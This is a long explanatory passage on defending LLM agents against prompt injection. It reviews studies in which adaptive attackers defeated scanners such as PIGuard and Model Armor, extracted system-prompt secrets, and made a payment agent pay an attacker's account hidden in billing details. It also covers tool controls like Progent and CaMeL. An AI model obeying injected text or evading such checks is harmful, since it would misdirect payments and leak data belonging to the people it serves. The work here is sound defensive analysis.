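David C argued in December 2025 that language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. He describes detecting injections, training models to resist them and marking outside text as attempts to add that boundary. He accepts that they can make attacks harder, but advises companies to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain whatever product they buy, and to be wary of vendors who claim to "stop" it. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

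He also draws a lesson from the history of SQL injection. The attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults eventually made the attacks rare. He worries that companies are now building generative AI into most applications and will again add protection only after breaches, this time without an equivalent of the parameterised query to stop the attacks.

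A parameterised query is safe for every possible input, but no number of failed attacks could prove the same of a language model, so David C's reasoning seems sound on this point. Training might still reduce successful attacks to one in a million without making them impossible, and a company might accept that risk if the model drafts payments and a clerk checks them. Experiments can measure how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take.

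### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they expected to work best. In the automated attacks, software proposed an injection and used the result to revise its next attempt. When the target was a scanner, the software received the scanner's verdict and confidence score, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

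Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The reported success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel, but an adaptive attack reached 96%. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with knowledge of how it worked. The researchers also compared people with automated search on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

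These results are for a very well-equipped attacker. Someone emailing an accounts department does not normally see the scanner's score or get unlimited tries. The researchers also warn that the rates are not comparable across defences, because they reused each defence's original test. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell models with competing safeguards, but the defences they broke included a Google product. The experiment shows that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of how a defence will perform once someone tries to get past it.

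Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker. Their program, AutoDojo, has no information about which defence the agent has, if any, or what the user has asked for. Its only feedback is the number of times each injection worked. A language model reads a ranking of past attempts, suggests why some did better and writes a new injection, and the program repeats this six times. The main tests combined 57 user tasks with the attackers' goals to make 389 cases in banking, workplace chat and travel.

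On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, PIGuard blocked every static attack, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Their success rate was already 26.0% after two rounds of rewriting and reached only 30.8% after twelve. Switching from static attacks to AutoDojo's raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. PromptGuard hardly worked even against the static attacks, which succeeded 54.2% of the time with it and 58.6% without it.

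The table compares five models with and without PIGuard. It shows only adaptive attacks because no static attack succeeded with PIGuard in place. "Tasks completed" refers to legitimate tasks in runs with no attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, PIGuard | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 28.0% |
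| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 8.7% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 16.5% | 45.6% | 10.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 1.8% | 47.4% | 0.8% |

The worst result in the last column, 28.0%, comes from an old model that readily follows injected instructions. Claude-Haiku-4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks without a scanner. Adding PIGuard prevented one more attack in a hundred, but the agent completed about a third fewer of its legitimate tasks. As models become more resistant, a scanner that deletes text can prevent fewer attacks but still deletes about as much.

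The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. In the banking tasks on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard did not reduce the number of legitimate tasks completed, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.4% without it. In the travel tasks, it cut successful attacks from about 35% to 8.6%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 65% to 25%. The exact numbers are unreliable because there were only 16 banking and 20 travel tasks, and each test was run only once. Still, a company with an accounts assistant would learn more from testing a scanner on its own invoices than from a vendor's average.

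One banking case shows why the protection was so weak. The user asked the agent to pay a bill. The static attack was a direct instruction to the agent to send money elsewhere, and PIGuard removed almost all of it. The adaptive attack placed the attacker's account among the billing details, with no sentence that read as a command. PIGuard left the bill unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

A better classifier might still have missed this, because suppliers do change banks and a truthful notice of new account details can have the same wording as a fraudulent one. The text can't establish whether the supplier owns the account. The application-code rule described earlier checks this by comparing the account with the one on file, regardless of how the bill is phrased.

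Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 31.1% when the user named the action but left details such as the amount or payee to a document. They succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required, though there were only 24 such cases. Paying invoices from emails means taking the payee and amount from a document, so careful instructions to an accounts assistant can't avoid this weakness.

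When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because it rewrote injections to get past the scanner in ways that made them less effective at influencing the agent. This suggests that a scanner can weaken some attacks that it doesn't detect. A developer could retrain the scanner on AutoDojo's output, but the researchers point out that the attacker can then run AutoDojo again on the retrained version. They found the strongest protection in defences that restrict where the inputs to a tool call may come from, such as CaMeL, which the next section covers.

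### Filtering output for known secrets

Scanning a model's output is easier when the company knows exactly what must not get out. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An attacking program then tried to extract them by direct prompt injection. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker sent ten messages per round and rewrote the most successful ones for the next, for up to 500 rounds.

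The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, ranging from no defence to all defences combined. A defence failed when a reply revealed all three secrets or nearly the whole system prompt. Input scanning failed first, after 39 rounds, although it combined a list of attack patterns with a language model that looked for anything the list missed. Security rules in the system prompt failed after 49 rounds, tags around the user's text after 84, an instruction that the system prompt outranked the user after 247, and repeating the rules at the end of the prompt after 277.

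Most of these defences had seemed sound in an initial test of 25 rounds. The attacker would get nothing, or a few words of the instructions, for a long time and then extract everything in a single round. A company that tries a few dozen attacks before launch could easily stop before reaching that round.

Only the two configurations with output filtering prevented all leaks. In both, ordinary application code compared each reply with the system prompt and blocked any reply that contained part of it. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

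The way they counted leaks is a bigger problem. The scoring program recorded a leak only if the reply contained one of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter is designed to block exactly these replies, so a count close to zero was almost guaranteed. Both the filter and the scoring program would have missed a secret that the model reworded or encoded. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also observed the attacker learning about secrets from changes in how the model refused, without the model printing them, and no check on the printed text can prevent that.

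So the result supports the narrow claim that an attacker can't persuade an exact-match filter to ignore a match, however thoroughly they have misled the model. This is an advantage over asking the model to keep a secret, and such a filter is easy to add. The experiment did not measure how many legitimate replies the filter would block.

The filter works because the forbidden text is short and known in advance, but few of the accounts assistant's risks involve text like that. A payment to a criminal's account contains no secret. A summary of a confidential contract may share no long phrase with the original, and a company can't list every sentence that would be damaging if it leaked. Passwords, customer numbers and other data with a fixed format are better candidates, provided that the filter also covers tool calls, since an agent can email data without including it in a reply. For credentials,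 Deep and colleagues have a better solution, which is to leave them out of the prompt and let separate software use them, so that the model has no password to reveal.

The principle of checking in ordinary code also applies to the rule that accepts payments only to accounts on file, since that rule compares an account with a known list. However, the experiment provides no evidence about how well such rules work in practice.

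The paper gives some support to combining defences. Each defence other than output filtering had failed badly on its own, but when all of them were used together without output filtering, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and none revealed a complete secret in a form the scoring program could recognise. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools by name. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, especially if a person or a second program looked for disguised leaks.

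### What developers report about current models

The experiments on trained-in resistance so far used research defences or older models. Developers publish their own results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. For its July 2026 card, Anthropic used a benchmark that it built with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks come from a competition in which people searched for injections that would make agents leak data, destroy files or send money, and were chosen because they worked on several models.

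According to Anthropic, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's model, Anthropic reports 3.1% and 20.0%. Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another company, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

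Anthropic reported all these figures, including those for competitors, and had an interest in the comparison. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so on that point the comparison doesn't favour Anthropic. A greater weakness is that the attacks are a fixed list that nobody revised in response to Opus 5. Anthropic cautions in the card that fixed lists can create a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues.

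The card also has tests with adaptive attackers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in the card's 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The scenarios and software were also Anthropic's, so a company that builds its own browser agent might get a different result.

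The same model's resistance to prompt injection can vary greatly with the type of work. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated software through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

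Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one very strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some scenarios are probably so resistant that more tries of the same kind don't help. But an attacker who learns from failures can do better than independent attempts would suggest, as the sudden breakthroughs in Deep and colleagues' experiment show. The calculation is most useful as a warning about single-attempt rates. It also understates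 the reach of someone who attacks many companies at once. Sending the same email to 50 companies, with a 5% chance of success at each, would produce an average of 2.5 successes, whether or not the outcomes were related.

The developers' results are consistent with David C's argument but make it less alarming. None of the models has been shown to be immune, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Yet the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half between two consecutive Anthropic models tested on the same list of attacks. That is much faster progress than the lack of a complete fix would suggest. It matters most to companies whose attackers have few chances and little to gain. For an assistant that can move large sums and reads email from anyone, a 2% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts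 is still high.

### False alarms

Most documents a company receives are harmless, so a scanner that wrongly flags even a small share of them produces many false alerts. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a scanner detects 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. Scanning a million documents would give these results:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
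| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine. Reviewing the alerts at two minutes each would take over eight weeks of full-time work, and after a few hundred false ones the reviewer might well start dismissing them unread. For half of the alerts to be genuine at the same detection rate, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless documents.

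The assumed share of malicious documents matters as much as the quality of the scanner. If one document in 100 were malicious, nearly half of the same scanner's alerts would be genuine. A scanner is therefore more useful on a public mailbox that attracts many attacks than on an internal archive. The 95% detection rate also assumes that attackers don't adapt. If they did, the scanner would raise fewer true alerts but still raise the false ones.

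Scoring sentences separately makes false alarms more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-sentence emails will have at least one flagged sentence. An application that deletes flagged sentences might remove a delivery date or an invoice number without anyone noticing.

Harmless text that resembles an attack is the hardest test for a scanner. A supplier may write "please ignore my previous invoice", and a security newsletter may print an example of an injection. A scanner that has learned to react to such phrases will flag both. PIGuard's developers designed it to reduce this overreaction. Some of the tasks used by Ma and colleagues contain the same difficulty, because the user tells the agent to carry out a to-do list made up entirely of legitimate instructions. They didn't, however, assemble a collection of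 harmless look-alikes.

Such tasks made up 4 of the 57 in the main tests and 12 of the 60 in a second set, which covered software development, shopping and everyday errands. When the second set was run without attacks, PIGuard cut the share of tasks that Gemini-2.5-Flash completed from 36.7% to 5.0%, or three of the 60, and each of the two models tested with Protect AI completed only one. Ma and colleagues conclude from the main tests that these scanners remove harmless content the agent needs. They don't report how many of the failures came from the to-do lists, so the larger loss in the second set may have other causes too.

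Nasr and colleagues report that many of their successful injections had no obvious sign of malice, especially out of context. They argue that a scanner strict enough to flag them would also flag far more ordinary text. The detectors already had higher false-alarm rates than the other defences in the study.

### When a scanner is still worth having

Many attackers will not adapt to scanners. Someone who copies a known injection into thousands of emails may never find out which companies use one. PIGuard stopped the static attack on all five models in the main tests. DataFilter did nearly as well on some models while interfering much less with legitimate tasks. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it reduced the success rate of static attacks from 22.6% to 2.3%, and the agent completed slightly more legitimate tasks, though the increase was too small to mean much. Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks defeated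 every scanner they tried, still consider scanners useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

This advantage may shrink, because AutoDojo needs only a rented language model and a few rounds, and anyone can download the open scanners and test attacks on them in private. But some attackers still won't bother, as with ordinary spam.

A scanner is also easy to add, because it works with a hosted model whose weights the company cannot change and with an application that would take months to redesign. Its alerts can reveal attacks that the model would have ignored. Microsoft, for example, has integrated its scanner, Prompt Shields, with its security product Defender for Cloud, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the attacker sent nearly 400 messages before breaking the input scanner, so a security team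 that noticed the first hundred could have blocked the account.

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how the application responds to a flag. If it deletes text, the accounts assistant may lose part of a genuine invoice. If it disables the payment tool for that email and passes the email to the clerk, the clerk spends a few minutes on it and the supplier still gets paid. That is practical only if the clerk receives just a handful of flagged emails a day, so the company would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own correspondence before choosing the threshold.

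## Experiments on limiting what an agent can do

Scanners and training both miss some attacks, so a company has to expect that the model will eventually follow a hidden instruction. The company can still decide beforehand which actions the model can take, so that an attacker who controls it gains only what those actions allow. For example, an email can't make an assistant pay a criminal if the assistant has no means of paying anyone.

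The idea of limiting what a program can do is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised that every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. They called this least privilege, and valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also advised that systems should refuse access unless a rule grants it, and should check every access. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues trace several current defences for agents to these principles.

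Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can happen when a program has more authority than the person using it. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Nobody had tampered with the compiler. It had some authority of its own and some from the user, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular write.

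Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. If the compiler had required a capability instead of a file name, the user could not have supplied one for the billing file, because the user had no right to use that file. The accounts assistant resembles Hardy's compiler when an email supplies the account number for a payment, because the assistant has access to the payment system and the sender does not.

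### The Rule of Two

In 2025 Simon Willison proposed a quick test for dangerous combinations of access. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three parts of his "lethal trifecta": it can read private data, it takes in text from outsiders and it can send information out. Meta AI's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extended the test to other kinds of harm, such as altered files and unwanted purchases.

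Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes a rule that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, at least until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state (altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a database record or a bank balance) or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

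Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties. If it only drafted replies for the user to send, it would lose the third. The accounts assistant also has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, queries financial records and creates payments.

The rule is useful early in a project, when tools are easy to remove. But it is a rule of thumb, and the diagram Conffab describes goes too far in labelling every combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads outsiders' text and private records but cannot change anything might still give a clerk a false summary, and the clerk might act on it. As worded, the rule aims only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

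The rule applies to each session separately. If an agent keeps the text of a malicious email in its memory and gets access to the payment tool the next day, each session may satisfy the rule even though the two combined do not. A company that separates reading from paying therefore has to control what passes between them. Passing on an invoice number and an amount is much safer than passing on the full email.

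### Ways to enforce the limits

The simplest control is an allow list of tools. The application gives the agent only the tools on the list and refuses any other call. The list can vary by task, so an assistant asked to summarise today's invoices gets the mailbox tool but not the payment tool. However, an allow list can't block payments to criminals while allowing payments to suppliers, because both use the same tool.

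A per-call policy check also examines the inputs, as the payment rule does when it compares the account in each draft with the one on file. It can combine many such rules, including rules on amounts, and block any call that no rule allows.

Credentials are another, coarser limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions anyone authorised. The agencies recommend short-lived credentials, which give a thief little time to use a copy but do not prevent a hidden instruction from making the agent misuse a credential while it is still valid.

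In a sandbox with the network off by default, an agent that analyses spreadsheets can't upload them to an attacker's server. Sandboxes are less useful for agents that need to communicate. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox permits outgoing email but doesn't control what the emails contain, so an injected instruction can still make the agent send out confidential data in a plausible message.

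Human approval can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it works only as long as the person pays attention.

### The accounts assistant before and after

Suppose a developer in a hurry gives the accounts assistant the same access as a senior accountant. The company then reviews each permission and keeps only those the assistant needs to draft payments for a clerk.

| Access | Before | After | Attacks this removes |
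|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads every mailbox and sends to any address | Reads the accounts inbox and cannot send | Forwarding private messages; sending a malicious email to contacts |
| Invoices, orders and delivery records | Reads and edits | Reads only | Changing due dates; recording goods that never arrived |
| Suppliers' bank details | Reads and edits | Reads only | Replacing a supplier's account before a payment |
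| Payments | Drafts and approves any amount to any account | Drafts only, to the account on file, up to the amount owed for goods received | Paying a new account; overpaying; paying without a clerk |
| Payment reference | Any text | Invoice number only | Sending private data to the payee in the reference |
| Network | Any internet address | Only the model and the mail, database and payment servers | Uploading files to an attacker; downloading a malicious tool |
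| Credentials | A permanent password in the system prompt | Separate keys, added by a proxy and valid for one task | Leaking a password for later use |

The email with hidden bank details now fails even if the model follows it, and the manager's request for no overdue invoices can no longer lead the assistant to change due dates or pay for goods that never arrived. The mailbox search tool's key can only read one inbox, even if someone tampers with the tool.

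Some of these restrictions depend on others. Checking a payment against the supplier's account on file gives little protection if the assistant has permission to edit that record in the database, because a hidden instruction could make the assistant change the supplier's details and then request a payment that passes the check. The limit on amounts also needs delivery records that the assistant cannot alter.

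Removing editing rights causes the company almost no trouble, because the assistant never needed them to draft payments. The payment rule creates more work, because a programmer has to write it and the clerk has to handle bills without a purchase order, such as rent. Suppliers who change banks must wait until the clerk has confirmed the new account, preferably by phoning a number the company already had. The clerk also has to send any replies to suppliers.

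Even with these cuts, the assistant has all three properties in Meta's rule. It reads text from outsiders, has access to financial records and changes state by creating drafts. It therefore still needs the clerk's approval under the rule.

### How AgentDojo measures attacks and useful work

Experiments on these controls mostly use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it with four simulated workplaces and 74 tools in total. One workplace has email, a calendar and cloud storage; the others cover the chat program Slack, banking and travel. The agent does each task by calling tools, and its calls change the simulated data. For example, a payment lowers the account balance.

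The researchers wrote 97 tasks for users and 27 goals for attackers. They paired every task with every goal in the same workplace, which produced 629 cases across four workplaces. Banking, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases. In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere an outsider could realistically control, such as the body of an email. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, describe more than 900 combinations, so results from different years may not cover the same cases.

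After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated data to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a language model because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model judging the results. They report the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly during an attack, and the attack success rate.

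The three numbers have to be read together, because an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but no utility. A weak model can also look secure because it tries to follow the attacker's instructions but can't complete the steps. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were often easier to attack, partly for this reason.

They also tested a simple allow list. Before the agent read any outside text, a language model chose the tools that the user's task required, and the application removed the rest. Attacks on GPT-4o then succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for a similar attack with no defence. The list worked well because many user tasks only involved reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something.

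The tool list could not help in the 17% of cases where the task itself needed the tools the attacker wanted. It also failed when the agent could not know in advance which tools it would need, for example when its tasks were set out in an email it had yet to read. Finer controls therefore need to be tested on payments and open-ended requests.

### Checking every call with Progent

Writing rules for every possible request would take a company a long time. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) automated the work in *Progent*. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tools and inputs the task needs. Ordinary software then blocks any tool call the rules don't allow. After each call, the language model may propose new rules based on what the agent has learned.

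Attackers could exploit these updates. If the user asks the agent to carry out the jobs listed in an email, the agent needs new permissions after reading it, and a malicious email could request permissions in the same way. Progent therefore checks each proposed update with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits more than another. If the current rule allows payments of up to £5,000 to one supplier's account, an update lowering the limit to £2,000 takes effect automatically, but adding a second account needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the company chose in advance.

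The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker manipulates the model that writes the rules. However, the initial rules may already be too broad, and someone could approve a bad update.

Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of utility. They simulated a careless user with an approver that accepted every update. They left out two travel attacks that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the listing could simply change the information in it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

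Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model, the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three workplaces and ran everything three times. The adaptive attack in the table presented the malicious action as a routine part of the task so that the rule-writing model would permit it. The last two columns give the share of user tasks completed during the standard attack.

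| Workplace | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Standard attacks that succeeded, Progent | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

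The average attack success rate understates both the danger and the improvement, because no attack worked in the third workplace even without a defence. In one run the researchers inspected there, the agent answered the user's question about a calendar and ignored the injection. For banking and Slack alone, Progent cut the average from about 39% to 6%. In the third workplace, it had no successful attacks to prevent and halved the number of completed tasks.

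The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording, meant for the rule-writing model, also made it less persuasive to the agent. In banking, however, it succeeded in roughly 8 of 216 attempts, compared with roughly 4 for the standard attack. The researchers describe this difference as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either of the deviations they report. With so few successes, the difference may still be due to chance.

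This is much weaker evidence than the tests in which Nasr and colleagues broke the scanners, because Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single adaptive attack by hand and did not try to optimise it. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security products on the same principle, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. They say it does not establish that controls outside the model are harder to defeat.

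The stronger evidence comes from AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' program for rewriting injections automatically. On GPT-4o-mini, its attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent, slightly less often than the static attacks did. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, adapting the attack raised the success rate with Progent from 1.5% to 3.6%. These figures may be somewhat low, because AutoDojo developed its attacks against a different rule-writing model from the one used in the final test.

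Progent's overhead and its effect on task completion depend heavily on the model and the task. In LaunchSafe's test, it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model writes the first rules and reviews them after every tool call. When Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the rules, Progent reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points across five models. The large losses in task completion in LaunchSafe's test may therefore have occurred partly because the model that wrote the rules was too weak.

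A better model does not solve the problem for open-ended work. Ma and colleagues also used tasks from a second benchmark, AgentDyn. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of those tasks instead of 46.7%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 1.7% instead of 36.7%.

The accounts assistant can avoid much of this cost because it does the same job every day, so a programmer can write its rules once instead of having a model generate them for each invoice. On Agent Security Bench, Shi and colleagues found that hand-written rules could reduce attack success to zero. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cautions that writing such rules is error-prone and that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being complete and correct. Test cases for the payment rule should therefore include unusual but legitimate invoices as well as fraudulent ones.

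### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Progent checks the actions an agent attempts, but not what prompted them or where their inputs came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, separates planning a task from reading outside text.

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay invoice 2041 if it matches the purchase order. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program. The program finds the email, extracts the amount, looks up the order and the supplier's account, compares the amounts and creates a draft. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source. Before creating the draft, the software checks these labels against the company's policies, one of which might require the account number to come from the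 supplier register.

Hidden text in the email cannot add a step, because the program was complete before either model read the email. It can still make the quarantined model return a false amount. If that amount exceeds the order, the comparison fails and there is no draft, but an amount that is too high yet within the order would pass.

Narisetty and colleagues cite the original CaMeL results. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Those results came from OpenAI's o3 model. Ma and colleagues found much larger losses with other models, two of which are in the table. DRIFT and ROPE are two other designs that restrict an agent's actions.

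| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

DRIFT plans a sequence of actions and uses a language model to check whether new instructions conflict with the user's request. Attackers could target that model, and AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL gave the best protection on GPT-4o-mini but left the agent unable to do most of its work. On GPT-5.4-mini, all the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were in travel tasks. Some of these may have only changed which hotel the agent picked, since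 CaMeL is not designed to prevent misleading text.

ROPE, a 2026 design, keeps more of the agent's usefulness. It tracks only the origin of sensitive inputs, such as the payee of a transfer, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. On AgentDyn with ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% undefended, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Flash's completion rate fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Ma is also the lead author of the ROPE paper, so an independent test would be valuable.

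The banking results are the most relevant to the accounts assistant. With either model in the table, no adaptive attack succeeded in the 144 banking cases against CaMeL or ROPE. With ROPE, each model completed only one fewer of the 16 banking tasks than it did undefended. The scanner PIGuard let through more than half of the adaptive attacks in banking on GPT-4o-mini. A plausible reason for the difference is that CaMeL and ROPE check where an account number came from, which the wording of an invoice cannot change.

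These designs depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of them treat anything the user types as trusted. If a clerk pasted in a supplier's email containing an attacker's text, that text would therefore have the clerk's own authority. The same researchers also say that FIDES, a similar system from 2025, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. An accounts department would do better to treat unlabelled data as untrusted, although this would block some legitimate payments until someone corrected the labels.

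CaMeL's developers also showed that it can leak information indirectly. An attacker may be able to infer a private value from what the program does, such as whether it stops with an error. A company also has to rebuild its agent around CaMeL and write policies for each tool, while Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive new policies. They report that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model in an earlier evaluation on AgentDyn.

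### What approval adds

Many of these designs leave a decision to a person when the rules don't settle it. Progent requires approval only when an update would widen the agent's permissions, which Shi and colleagues found was true of 6% of updates on AgentDojo. At that rate, if an accounts department handled 200 invoices a day and each led to five updates, the clerk would see about 60 requests instead of 1,000. That is far fewer, but answering 60 technical questions a day could still become routine.

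Shi and colleagues report an attack success rate of zero when Progent was combined with human review. They assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject a malicious address. The result shows what careful review could achieve, but not how a less attentive reviewer would perform. When every request was accepted instead, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time. On those tests, most of the protection therefore came from the automatic rules, and careless approval would have added little risk. A more determined attack on the approval step could change that.

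Neither Progent study measured how often people approve requests without reading them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause approval fatigue and give attackers a person to deceive. A company can calculate the effect on security if it knows how often its staff read requests and how often they notice fraud in the ones they read. If a clerk reads half of the requests and notices nine in ten of the frauds among them, the clerk will stop 45% of the fraudulent requests and approve the other 55%.

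A company could measure this by adding harmless test requests to the queue, such as a draft with an obviously wrong amount, and counting how many the clerk rejects. The approval screen should show supplier account details from the company's records, not from the assistant's summary, which a hidden instruction may have influenced.

### Harm through permitted actions

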